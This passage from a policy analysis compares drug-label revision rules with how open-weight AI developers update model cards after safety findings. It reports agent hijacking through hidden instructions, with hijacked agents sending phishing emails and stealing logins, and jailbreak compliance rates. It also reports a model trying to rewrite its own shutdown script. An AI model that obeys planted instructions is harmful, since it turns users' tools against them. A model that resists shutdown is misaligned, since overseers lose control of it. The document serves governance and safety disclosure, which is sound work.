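Developers can also inspect public derivatives. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found some built for malicious tasks. A developer can search the hub for descendants of its own model, see what their makers advertise, and test the popular ones. If a derivative's maker doesn't name the parent model, some techniques can infer it from the weights, though Tse and colleagues say that a determined person can defeat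 them. The search doesn't reveal private derivatives or how many people use each public one.

Finally, many developers of open weights also sell access to the same models. DeepSeek's card for its R1-0528 model, as reproduced by the inference host FriendliAI, directs readers to DeepSeek's chat website and API. DeepSeek can look for misuse among those customers and assume that some people with private copies are doing similar things. Tse and colleagues similarly suggest inferring how people misuse downloaded models from abuse of comparable proprietary ones, and sharing early warnings across the industry. Watching paying customers probably works better for detecting accidents than crime. A hospital that runs its own copy will make many of the same mistakes as one that pays for access, but a criminal who worries about being caught has a reason to avoid the developer's servers.

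### Why the risk can change when the weights do not

The weights of a downloaded model stay the same, but people connect the model to new tools, learn how to get better results from it and use it for new purposes. A test result from the week of release can therefore become misleading even if the testers made no mistakes.

Tools can greatly improve a model's performance. According to its model card, V3.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 15.9% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 29.8% when it could run Python code and search the web. Some developers remove hazardous material from their training data so that the model never learns it, but Tse and colleagues warn that the model can still use such material if someone supplies it through a search tool.

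People also get better at elicitation, the methods that bring out what a model can do. V3.1 has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Users switch it on by changing the template, the fixed text that surrounds each message, without changing the weights. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the model scored 49.8% with thinking off and 88.4% with it on. DeepSeek tested both modes, but users sometimes discover a better prompt or way of organising the work long after release.

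Even repeating the same test can change the result. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, and it completed the whole attack once. A tester who made a single attempt would most likely have reported that the model couldn't do it. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, which ten attempts are too few to establish, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and poorly protected networks.

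Further training can bring out still more capabilities, although it changes the weights. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training, according to a passage quoted in *GLM-5.3*, an Italian analysis of the release. A risk assessment of GLM-5.2 as released would have understated how capable a well-funded team could make its base model.

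New uses create risks that the original tests didn't cover. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26% of the time when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. A company that had tested its product in English would therefore see a different rate after launching it in Chinese.

Deployers make a bigger change when they turn a chatbot into an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. Such instructions may make a chatbot give a silly answer, but they may make an agent send someone the user's passwords.

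Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests after a material change, for example in a model's tools or its abilities as an agent. They mean changes made by the developer, but the same rule would make sense for changes made by others, such as the release of a popular agent program that thousands of people connect to a two-year-old model.

### A finding about DeepSeek's models, and the card a year later

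On 30 September 2025, CAISI reported tests of three open-weight DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, alongside four American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

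The hijacking result is more useful for a warning than the jailbreak result, because honest deployers don't want anyone to hijack their agents and can take precautions if they know about the weakness. Jailbreak resistance offers limited protection when people who run a model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway, as CAISI noted in its later report on GLM-5.2.

CAISI called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, which implies that V3.1 was no more secure. V3.1 is also the one DeepSeek promoted for agent work. Its model card advertises "smarter tool calling" and explains how to connect it to coding and search agents.

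On 8 September 2026, more than eleven months after CAISI's report, the V3.1 card on Hugging Face still had its benchmark scores, setup instructions and licence, but it contained no safety warning and didn't mention CAISI's findings. DeepSeek had either never added a warning or had removed it. Hugging Face counted 229,363 downloads of the model in the preceding month, so people were probably still seeing the card.

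DeepSeek edits its repositories after release. DeepSeek's *Commit History* for a model in its R1 family lists three changes to the card after the release. Each is labeled only "Update README.md", so a reader has to compare the versions to learn what changed. In March 2026 the most recent entry was an update to the citation details. DeepSeek also discloses some defects in its cards. The card for V3.1-Terminus, an update to V3.1, describes a known problem with the number format of some weights, which engineers need to know about when they load the model. Engineers who connect the model to a company's email need to know about hijacking at least as much.

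DeepSeek may have left the findings out because it saw the whole evaluation as hostile. CAISI's announcement included a statement from the US commerce secretary about "American vs. adversary AI". But distrust of CAISI would be a good reason to repeat the tests, which DeepSeek could do more easily than almost anyone. CAISI has also published a favorable finding about a Chinese model, reporting that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

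DeepSeek might also have thought that newer models had made the finding irrelevant, though the download figures suggest it still mattered. Or it might have decided that the weakness was already public and fell below whatever threshold it uses for changing a card. Someone who found V3.1 through the hub could not have known which explanation was true, or even that CAISI had tested the model.

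## Deciding when a finding requires a revision, and how soon

DeepSeek may have had a good reason for leaving CAISI's findings out of the V3.1 card, but it never had to give one. A drug company in the same position would have had to compare the findings with a written standard of evidence. If the FDA thought the label should change, the company would have had 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it disagreed.

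### The evidence standard for a drug warning

An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 201.57(c)(6), requires manufacturers to add a clinically significant hazard to the "warnings and precautions" section of a drug's label "as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug. They must do this even without proof that the drug causes the hazard. A hazard is clinically significant, roughly, if it is serious or should affect how doctors use the drug.

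Proof would often come too late. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 50,000, a trial would need about 150,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, but most drugs reach the market after trials on a few thousand.

The standard varies by section of the drug label. A manufacturer can list a harm under "adverse reactions" if there is some basis to believe the drug caused it. The FDA mainly reserves boxed warnings, the most prominent kind, for hazards that may kill or seriously injure people.

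FDA guidance from 2011 suggests how to judge whether there is reasonable evidence that a drug causes a harm. Manufacturers should consider how often doctors report the harm, whether it is more common among patients taking the drug than among those on a placebo, whether larger doses make it more common, and whether related drugs cause it. Developers can similarly check whether a model fails more often than comparable models, whether it gets worse when it has more tools, and whether its predecessor had the same weakness.

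A few days of repeat testing can often settle whether a model has a particular weakness, while a suspicion about a drug may remain unresolved for years. Developers therefore have a weaker excuse than drug companies for delaying a revision while they wait for evidence.

The comparison with drug labels is imperfect because a label mostly describes a standard product that patients take at standard doses, whereas deployers run the same weights with different instructions, tools and numerical precision. A failure may come from the tester's software rather than the weights. Before warning everyone, a developer should check whether the problem appears in more than one setup, or else say which setup the warning covers.

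### Strengthening a label before the FDA approves the change

Drug manufacturers normally need the FDA's approval before they make an important change to a label. 21 CFR 314.70(c)(6)(iii) makes an exception for changes that add or strengthen a warning. The manufacturer sends the FDA the new wording and can start using it as soon as the agency receives it. The FDA reviews the wording afterwards and can reject it.

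The manufacturer must base the change on "newly acquired information". This can include a new analysis of old data, but it must reveal a risk of a different type, or of greater severity or frequency, than the manufacturer had previously reported to the FDA. The evidence must also meet the standard for the relevant part of the label. Boxed warnings need approval first, because they also appear in the label's opening summary, which this exception does not cover. Makers of generic drugs cannot use the exception to depart from the brand-name label.

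Under FDA rules, a company can add a warning quickly but generally has to persuade the agency before removing one. On a model hub, a developer can delete a warning as easily as add one, and either edit may appear in the history as "Update README.md". Developers could voluntarily follow the FDA's approach by adding a warning on reasonable evidence and removing it only after repeating the tests and publishing the results.

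### When the FDA orders a change

Until 2007, the FDA had no power to order a particular change to the label of a drug already on sale. It negotiated with Merck for more than a year over how the label of the painkiller Vioxx should describe the drug's heart risks. Congress then added section 505(o)(4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which sets out a procedure with deadlines:

1. The FDA notifies the manufacturer of new safety information that it believes belongs on the label.
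2. Within 30 days, the manufacturer proposes new wording or explains in writing why the label should stay the same.
3. If the FDA disagrees with the answer, the two sides discuss it for up to 30 days, unless the FDA extends the discussions.
4. Within 15 days after the discussions end, the FDA may order a change.
5. Within 15 days of the order, the manufacturer submits the new label, unless it has appealed.

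These steps add up to 90 days, and the FDA can shorten them to protect public health. But the 90 days begin only when the FDA notifies the manufacturer, and the agency may spend much longer deciding whether to do so.

Open-weight developers could usefully copy step 2 by promising to answer every credible report within 30 days, either by revising the card or by publishing their reasons for not revising it. If DeepSeek had made and kept such a promise, readers of the V3.1 card would have known whether the company had repeated CAISI's tests and got a different result, or had thought the weakness too minor to mention.

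### Who is responsible for the label

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered whether a manufacturer can rely on the FDA's approval of its label. A physician assistant had injected Diana Levine with Wyeth's nausea drug Phenergan by IV push, a fast method. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label mentioned the danger but did not tell clinicians to avoid IV push.

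Wyeth argued that it could not have obeyed both the FDA, which had approved the label, and a state court that wanted a stronger one. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning first and sought approval afterwards. Justice Stevens wrote that "the manufacturer bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". The Court pointed out that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers had better access to information about their own drugs. It left manufacturers a defence if there is clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

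The reasoning applies well to model cards. Government testers reach so few models that a developer can't treat the absence of a government warning as evidence that its card is accurate. The analogy is weaker on how much the company knows, because US law requires drug companies to collect and report the side effects they hear about, while the developer of an open-weight model may hear about very little. It is fair to hold the developer responsible for correcting what it knows to be wrong, but less fair to assume that it knows more than everyone else years after release.

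### The European procedure for drugs

In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) examines drug signals. Its members include experts from national regulators and representatives of patients and doctors. When the agency or a national regulator confirms that a signal deserves attention, PRAC considers it at one of its monthly meetings.

PRAC often asks the manufacturer to review all the evidence it holds. If the committee decides the product information should change, it publishes the wording and usually gives the affected companies about two months to apply for the change. A company that discovers an urgent danger can act sooner. It tells the regulator what restriction it wants to introduce, and the restriction takes effect unless the regulator objects within 24 hours.

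One PRAC decision can cover every company that sells the same active ingredient. Nobody can make such a decision for a model and all its derivatives, so each developer may have to decide whether a finding applies to its own model. PRAC also publishes its conclusion when it decides against a change, so a doctor who has heard about a possible side effect can find out that PRAC reviewed it.

### How long drug warnings take

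Even with these rules, warnings often arrive late. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and reported in *JAMA* in 2017 that 71 later had a significant safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

That figure includes the time before anyone noticed a problem. In a 2022 *BMJ* paper, Sanket Dhodapkar and colleagues examined what happened afterwards to 603 potential signals that the FDA had listed from 2008 to 2019. The FDA had resolved 413 of them by December 2021, and the other 190 had been open for at least two years. Most of the signals led to regulatory action, often a label change.

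Phenergan's boxed warning took even longer. Wyeth learned of an amputation in 1967 and worked with the FDA to change the label, but amputations continued. The FDA required the boxed warning in September 2009, six months after the Supreme Court's decision and 42 years after that first case.

A four-year delay would outlast the period in which many open-weight models are popular. CAISI published its findings on V3.1 about six weeks after DeepSeek released the model, and people were still downloading it in large numbers a year later. A warning in the first few months could have reached most of them. Developers don't have to wait for a regulator, reprint leaflets or coordinate with pharmacies, so nearly all the remaining delay comes from deciding whether to make the change.

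### Documentation under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, including large language models, since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers can use the Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments, to show that they comply. Meta announced that it would not sign the Code, and developers that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

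The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* commits developers to keep documentation about a model and to update it when the information changes in a relevant way. They must keep every earlier version until ten years after the model reaches the market. This would let an investigator reconstruct what a developer was telling people on a given date. A hub's version history also preserves earlier versions of a model card, unless the developer deletes the repository.

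The Commission's AI Office can request the documentation. Companies that build AI systems on the model, called "downstream providers", receive the latest version of the parts intended for them. They can also ask for anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer normally has to answer within 14 days. The developer is encouraged to consider publishing the documentation but does not have to.

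A deployer who asks whether a model has any newly discovered weaknesses could therefore be entitled to an answer. But one who hasn't heard of any has no reason to ask, and the commitment sets no deadline for updating the documentation. The Commission's standard form covers matters such as architecture, licence, training data and energy use, so it is better suited to describing how a developer built and distributes a model than to recording hazards that researchers find later.

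Many open-weight developers don't have to do even this. The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which broadly means risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

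DeepSeek's V3.1 probably falls below that line. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of weights in use at any one time by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six:

*6 × 37 billion active weights × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations*

That is about a third of the threshold, and DeepSeek published V3.1 under the permissive MIT licence. The model therefore probably qualifies for the exemption, in which case this part of the Act would not have required DeepSeek to record CAISI's findings anywhere.

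The exemption makes sense for facts that anyone can check by inspecting the release, such as the architecture of V3.1, which hasn't changed since DeepSeek published it. But nobody can learn from the weights file that a government laboratory later found a weakness in the model, so publishing the weights doesn't replace an updated card.

### Model Reports for the most advanced models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also commits developers of models with systemic risk to assessing each model throughout its life, with light tests at chosen points, monitoring after release and attention to serious incidents. The assessment should account for the software that people may foreseeably combine with the model and the computing power available to run it.

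Before release, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, which includes its reasons for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. The Code gives five examples:

1. A condition has occurred that the developer had said would invalidate its reasoning.
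2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially.
3. People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because testers now have better methods.

Several of these can happen years after anyone last changed the weights. A better way of prompting an old model would fit the fifth example, and a popular new agent program could fit the third. This makes the list more useful for open-weight models than a rule that applies only when a developer makes a change.

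The updated report must include a changelog describing what changed, why and when. The developer has a "reasonable" time to finish the update and then five business days to give it to the AI Office. For its most capable models, the developer must normally send a new report at least every six months.

Deployers receive much less information than the AI Office, which gets the full changelog but can't install filters on deployers' servers. The developer publishes a summary of the Model Report and its updates only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive information. The summary must describe the assessment results and safety measures in general terms, so a deployer may learn that the developer still considers a model acceptable but not which test changed or whether to switch off a tool.

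Some parts of a Model Report describe how to misuse the model and should stay confidential. But the Code doesn't prevent a developer from copying the precautions into the model card on the same day it updates the report.

The Safety and Security Chapter also covers few companies. Its chairs said in 2025 that they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models might meet the computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and limit the obligations to frontier models. If the Commission does this, an open-weight model may fall outside the chapter just as its use becomes widespread.

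### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version of one, but a finding about an unchanged model doesn't require a new report.

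The law does set deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, but an alarming test result normally wouldn't qualify. The report also goes to the state rather than to deployers.

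SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a large developer stated in a model card that its model could not assist a major cyberattack, and later learned that it could, leaving the statement in place might break this rule. The developer could argue that the statement was reasonable when first made. Courts would have to decide whether keeping it online counts as making it again.

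New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new state office, which is much shorter than California's normal deadline. Like SB 53, it focuses on incidents. Neither state has adopted anything like the FDA's rule that a manufacturer must revise a label on reasonable evidence of harm, without waiting for proof.

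Chinese guidance comes closer to addressing open-weight users directly. A national standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules for disclosing risks and to tell users what security responsibilities come with a downloaded model. The framework's recommendations are not legally binding. Including communities as well as developers is sensible, because a hub can remind people to check for warnings even after a developer has closed down.

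### What open-weight developers have promised

Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI has a stronger rule for new tests than for new warnings. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after material changes, and they want the intensity of monitoring to depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would be monitored continuously, while one well below the frontier would need much less monitoring. This is a reasonable way to divide limited testing time, but a weak model can still have a serious defect, such as giving dangerous medical advice.

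The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers should suspend the release of a red model. If they move a model into the red zone after release, mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses". Tse and colleagues suggest sharing early warnings and having hubs and deployers take over some monitoring. They recommend detailed model cards at release but set no trigger or deadline for revising them, although revising the card is the simplest response available to a developer who has just moved a released model into the red zone.

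According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework that current monitoring is weak. Meta and other developers therefore have good reason not to promise that they will detect every problem, but they can still promise to respond to problems that others report.

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will approve open-weight and hosted releases separately. Before it publishes any weights, it will test the model without the safety filters that run on its servers. It will rate each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

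The ratings are relative to other models. An L1 model is weaker than the strongest downloadable model in the given area. An L2 model matches or beats that model but is weaker than the leading closed models, and an L3 model has caught up with those too. DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model rated L2 or above. For L3, the company must also document a safety margin below its red lines, the outcomes it considers unacceptable.

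DeepSeek's risk policy allows it to pause a release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability if the remaining risk is too high, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Those options work while DeepSeek alone holds the weights. After release, the policy's most useful provision for deployers may be a new statement in future model cards that lists the risks DeepSeek evaluated and explains why it published the model.

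This statement would make later revisions easier to judge. V3.1's card contained no safety claims for CAISI's results to contradict. If DeepSeek rates a future model L1 for cyberattacks in its card, and an outside tester shows that the model would have been rated L2 with better prompting, readers can see which sentence is wrong. DeepSeek could then correct the rating and say whether its committee would still have approved the release.

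A relative rating can also become misleading as it ages. A model rated L3 at release may count as L1 a year later because rivals have improved, although it is still as capable of helping an attacker. A revised card should therefore date the rating and name the models used for comparison. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports DeepSeek's view that risk depends on a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and its surroundings, as well as its capability. Those resources and surroundings can change after release.

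A finding from the week before the policy shows why a card should specify the setup. Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters active. A revision that gave only the 12% figure would be accurate for DeepSeek's hosted service but would report less than a third of the rate for a private copy.

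### Triggers for changes to hosted models

Hosted models have the opposite problem from open-weight ones, because the developer can change the model without updating the documentation. A safety test may then describe a version that customers no longer use. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how well nine developers with hosted models and seven inference hosts disclose such changes.

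The study scored developers out of 37 on their public disclosure of details such as version numbers, changelogs and links between safety tests and the released model. The average was 16.4. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, while DeepSeek and Mistral each had 15. One person did the scoring and another checked the evidence, so small differences between companies don't mean much. What the companies disclose may also differ from what they track internally.

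Developers announced new products much more reliably than new risks. Eight of the nine kept public release notes, but only two flagged safety-related changes in them. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in the safety report. Among the hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model. It served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format, while Groq served the same weights without disclosing the precision.

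Open-weight developers have an advantage in tracing findings, because a hub's commit hash can identify the exact files a tester used. The host Replicate similarly gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents. Developers can start checking a finding immediately if it includes such an identifier, while a complaint about "DeepSeek on some website" may take days to trace.

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace vague phrases such as "material change" with three triggers:

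| Trigger | Example | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gains a dangerous ability or refuses far fewer harmful requests | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Its answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | Someone changes the system prompt, filter, search tool or another part around the model | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

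They leave the exact thresholds open and warn that developers might tune their models to pass the chosen tests. Regulators could make this harder by changing the tests regularly or keeping some private.

The proposal is for hosted models, and Abraham and Bucknall leave its extension to open weights for future work. The component trigger would transfer easily to inference hosts, which control the software around the weights. Drift is less relevant to a private copy, since the same weights with the same settings should keep behaving much the same way. The capability trigger would need rewording so that open-weight developers respond when they learn that a model can do something dangerous, even if it always could and nobody had noticed.

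### One finding under different rules

The table compares the main rules. The last row is a proposal, and its deadline remains undecided.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who acts | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA labelling rules | Reasonable evidence that a drug causes a significant hazard | As soon as that evidence exists | Manufacturer | Doctors, pharmacists and the FDA |
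| Section 505(o)(4) | FDA notice of new safety information | 30 days to answer; about 90 days to submit an ordered change | Manufacturer | The FDA, then doctors and pharmacists |
| PRAC recommendation | Committee decides that product information should change | Usually about two months to apply | Manufacturers of the drug | Regulators, then doctors and patients |
| EU Code, transparency | Relevant change to documented information | None for the update; 14 days to answer a request | Developer, unless exempt | Downstream providers and, on request, the AI Office |
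| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Grounds to doubt that systemic risks are acceptable | Reasonable time, then five business days to submit | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Developer of a very large model | State authorities |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | Developer of a very large model | State office |
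| *Silent Updates* proposal | Change in capability, behaviour or components | A fixed period for component changes | Provider of a hosted model | The public |

Suppose a company that has signed the EU Code releases an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Its model card says that hidden instructions hijack an agent built on the model in 5% of attempts. On 1 March, a university team reports that 3 of its 20 attempts succeeded. If the true rate were 5%, about one in 13 such tests would have three or more successes, so the report is worth checking but doesn't show that the card is wrong.

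The company repeats the test 400 times with the team's files and settings and, by 8 March, has counted 60 successes, or 15%. Allowing for chance, the true rate in this setup is probably between about 11% and 19%, well above the figure in the card. The company knows of no victims.

Under a standard like the FDA's, the company would have to revise the card now. It has strong evidence of a hazard, and deployers can reduce the danger by limiting what their agents may do. The company could make the edit on 8 March. If it refused, and a regulator with the FDA's powers sent it a notice on 10 March, it would have to answer by 9 April. Discussions and an order could then delay the revised text until 8 June.

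The existing AI rules would probably not require the edit. The model is above the EU threshold, so the company can't use the open-source exemption, but the standard documentation form has no obvious place for a hijacking rate. Deployers might hear nothing unless they ask. One who asked about the model's limitations on 12 March should get an answer by 26 March.

Measure 7.6 would apply if the company had relied on the 5% figure when it judged the model's systemic risks acceptable. Theft of a few customers' passwords is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, though hijacking widespread enough to threaten essential services might. Even then, the company would owe its detailed update to the AI Office. The California and New York laws would not apply, because the model used too little computation and there has been no incident. The triggers in *Silent Updates* wouldn't apply either, since nobody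 has changed the model. Continuing to promote the 5% figure might still be risky under general laws against misleading advertising.

Suppose someone hijacks a hospital's AI agent and a patient dies as a result. The EU Code gives the model's developer ten days to send the AI Office an initial report after learning that the model was involved, but it sets no deadline for telling the other hospitals that run the same weights.

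## What a revised warning should say

A developer that decides to warn the other hospitals has to write something they can use. It will find few good examples to copy, because most model cards don't describe a specific risk, let alone explain what to do about it.

### Risk information in today's model cards

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and found cards for 99.6% of them. They counted 75.2% as having safety-specific fields and found an acceptable-use policy for 21.2%. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words a card contained. The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards tended to have many such words, and Qwen's had few.

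The 75.2% figure probably overstates the share of cards that warn of any risk. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords based on NIST's list of generative AI risks, and some of the keywords are very common. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so a card that only promotes a model's coding capabilities could count as discussing weapons. "Environment" counts towards environmental damage, although in a model card it often means the software needed to run the model.

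Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, got much lower figures in July. They used a program that builds a machine-readable inventory of a model from its repository to check 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The program found a safety risk assessment for 9.76% of the models and technical limitations for 16.74%.

The larger of the two studies includes tens of thousands of less popular models, and its program searched for particular kinds of information, whereas the other study's keyword search counted any matching word. The program also missed information, since it found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although intended use has been a standard heading since Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction rules may affect the results.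 The keyword search probably counts too much and the program probably counts too little, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how many cards contain a useful warning.

Older data suggest that very few models overall have risk documentation. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues) covered 461,181 model cards collected in July 2024. About 14% had a section on risks or limitations, but most of those sections contained only the template's instructions to the developer. Only 9,668 cards, or 2.1%, named a risk. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues) used a different method on data from June 2024 and found risk documentation for 2.2% of 456,545 usable models. It also found that, among 789 models on a public leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation.

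### Risks in cards and harms in the news

The cards that do list risks mostly cover bias and poor performance. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues used the same seven categories to sort the risks in model cards, 967 risks that researchers had described, and 869 incidents from news reports. Discrimination and toxic content made up about 44% of the risks in cards and 27% of the incidents. System failures and technical limits made up 37% of the risks in cards and 24% of the incidents. The table shows four of the other categories.

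| Kind of risk | Share of risks in model cards | Share of risks named by researchers | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The gap on malicious use is the most striking, but the sources partly account for it. News outlets are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a model that misreads long documents. The card figures also include copied text, so a paragraph that thousands of modifiers paste into their own cards counts thousands of times. Developers also have some reason to write less about fraud, since warnings do little against deliberate misuse.

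Vague descriptions of risks are a bigger problem for deployers. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues found entries such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", which are true of every model. Other entries were specific enough to use, such as a problem with texts longer than 128 tokens. The researchers argue that a risk description should at least specify the situation in which harm might occur.

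### How people respond to warnings

Psychologists who study product warnings usually break people's responses into stages. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a framework in which a message passes from a source through a channel to a receiver, who for an open-weight model is the deployer. The receiver must then pay attention to the message, understand it, find it consistent with their attitudes and beliefs, feel motivated to act, and act. A later version, reproduced in *Communicating Risks and Benefits*, divides attention into noticing a warning and staying with it long enough to take it in.

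*A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* points out that failure at any stage can stop the process. An engineer might notice that a model card has changed and read that the model "may generate harmful content". The engineer could understand and believe the sentence but still change nothing, because it doesn't suggest what to change.

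*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) combines 243 results from 66 articles and gives the average effect at each stage as a correlation. Zero means the label made no difference, and larger numbers mean a stronger effect.

| Outcome | Labels asking people to cut down or stop | Labels about using a product safely |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
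| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgment | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

If half of a group sees a label and half of the whole group takes the precaution, a correlation of 0.18 means that about 59% of those who saw the label took the precaution, compared with 41% of those who didn't see it. With a correlation of 0.39, the figures would be about 70% and 30%.

Labels about safe use changed behaviour much more than labels asking people to give something up. This is encouraging for developers, who can often recommend a precaution that lets deployers keep the model. But the experiments involved consumers, and an engineer who needs a manager's approval for a software change faces different obstacles. The figures for each stage also come from different sets of experiments, so multiplying them would not give the chance that a warning works.

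A warning's effect on belief is less predictable. *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals But Not Risk Beliefs* (Noar, Rohde and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of picture warnings, which motivate smokers to quit, and found that the pictures changed some of the ways people judged the risk but not their beliefs about it. Most smokers presumably knew already that smoking was dangerous, so the pictures could work by making that danger harder to ignore. A revised model card usually reports something new, so deployers need a reason to believe it.

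Specific warnings tend to work better than general ones, and instructions matter too. UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis of 24 studies in which warnings about particular health harms generally discouraged vaping more than warnings about addiction. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* cites a review by Ruiter and colleagues, who concluded that showing people that a precaution works and that they can manage it is more important than frightening them. Scottish doctors cut prescribing more sharply after a drug warning with specific instructions than after a more general one.

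Researchers know less about what people do after reading a warning than about whether they understand it. According to *Experimental Studies of Front-of-Package Nutrient Warning Labels*, most experiments on food warnings measured attention, comprehension and intentions, and few measured what people chose, bought or ate. There is therefore a stronger case that clear wording will help deployers understand a warning than that it will make them act on it.

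### The parts of a usable revision

Wogalter and colleagues recommend four parts for a warning: a signal word such as DANGER, the hazard, its consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. They favour explicit wording, such as "Severe lung injury can result" rather than a statement that someone could be injured, and instructions that name the type of mask to wear. A revised model card needs the same parts, with a severity level in place of the signal word.

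Those four parts are enough for a drum of solvent, which carries its own label, but someone reading a model card may be running an older version or a compressed copy. The revision should therefore list the affected versions, preferably with their commit hashes. It should also describe the conditions in which the failure happens, such as the language, task, tools or numerical precision. Precise conditions help unaffected deployers most. For example, a company that uses a model to sort invoices can skip a warning about failures that happen only when the model is asked for medicine doses.

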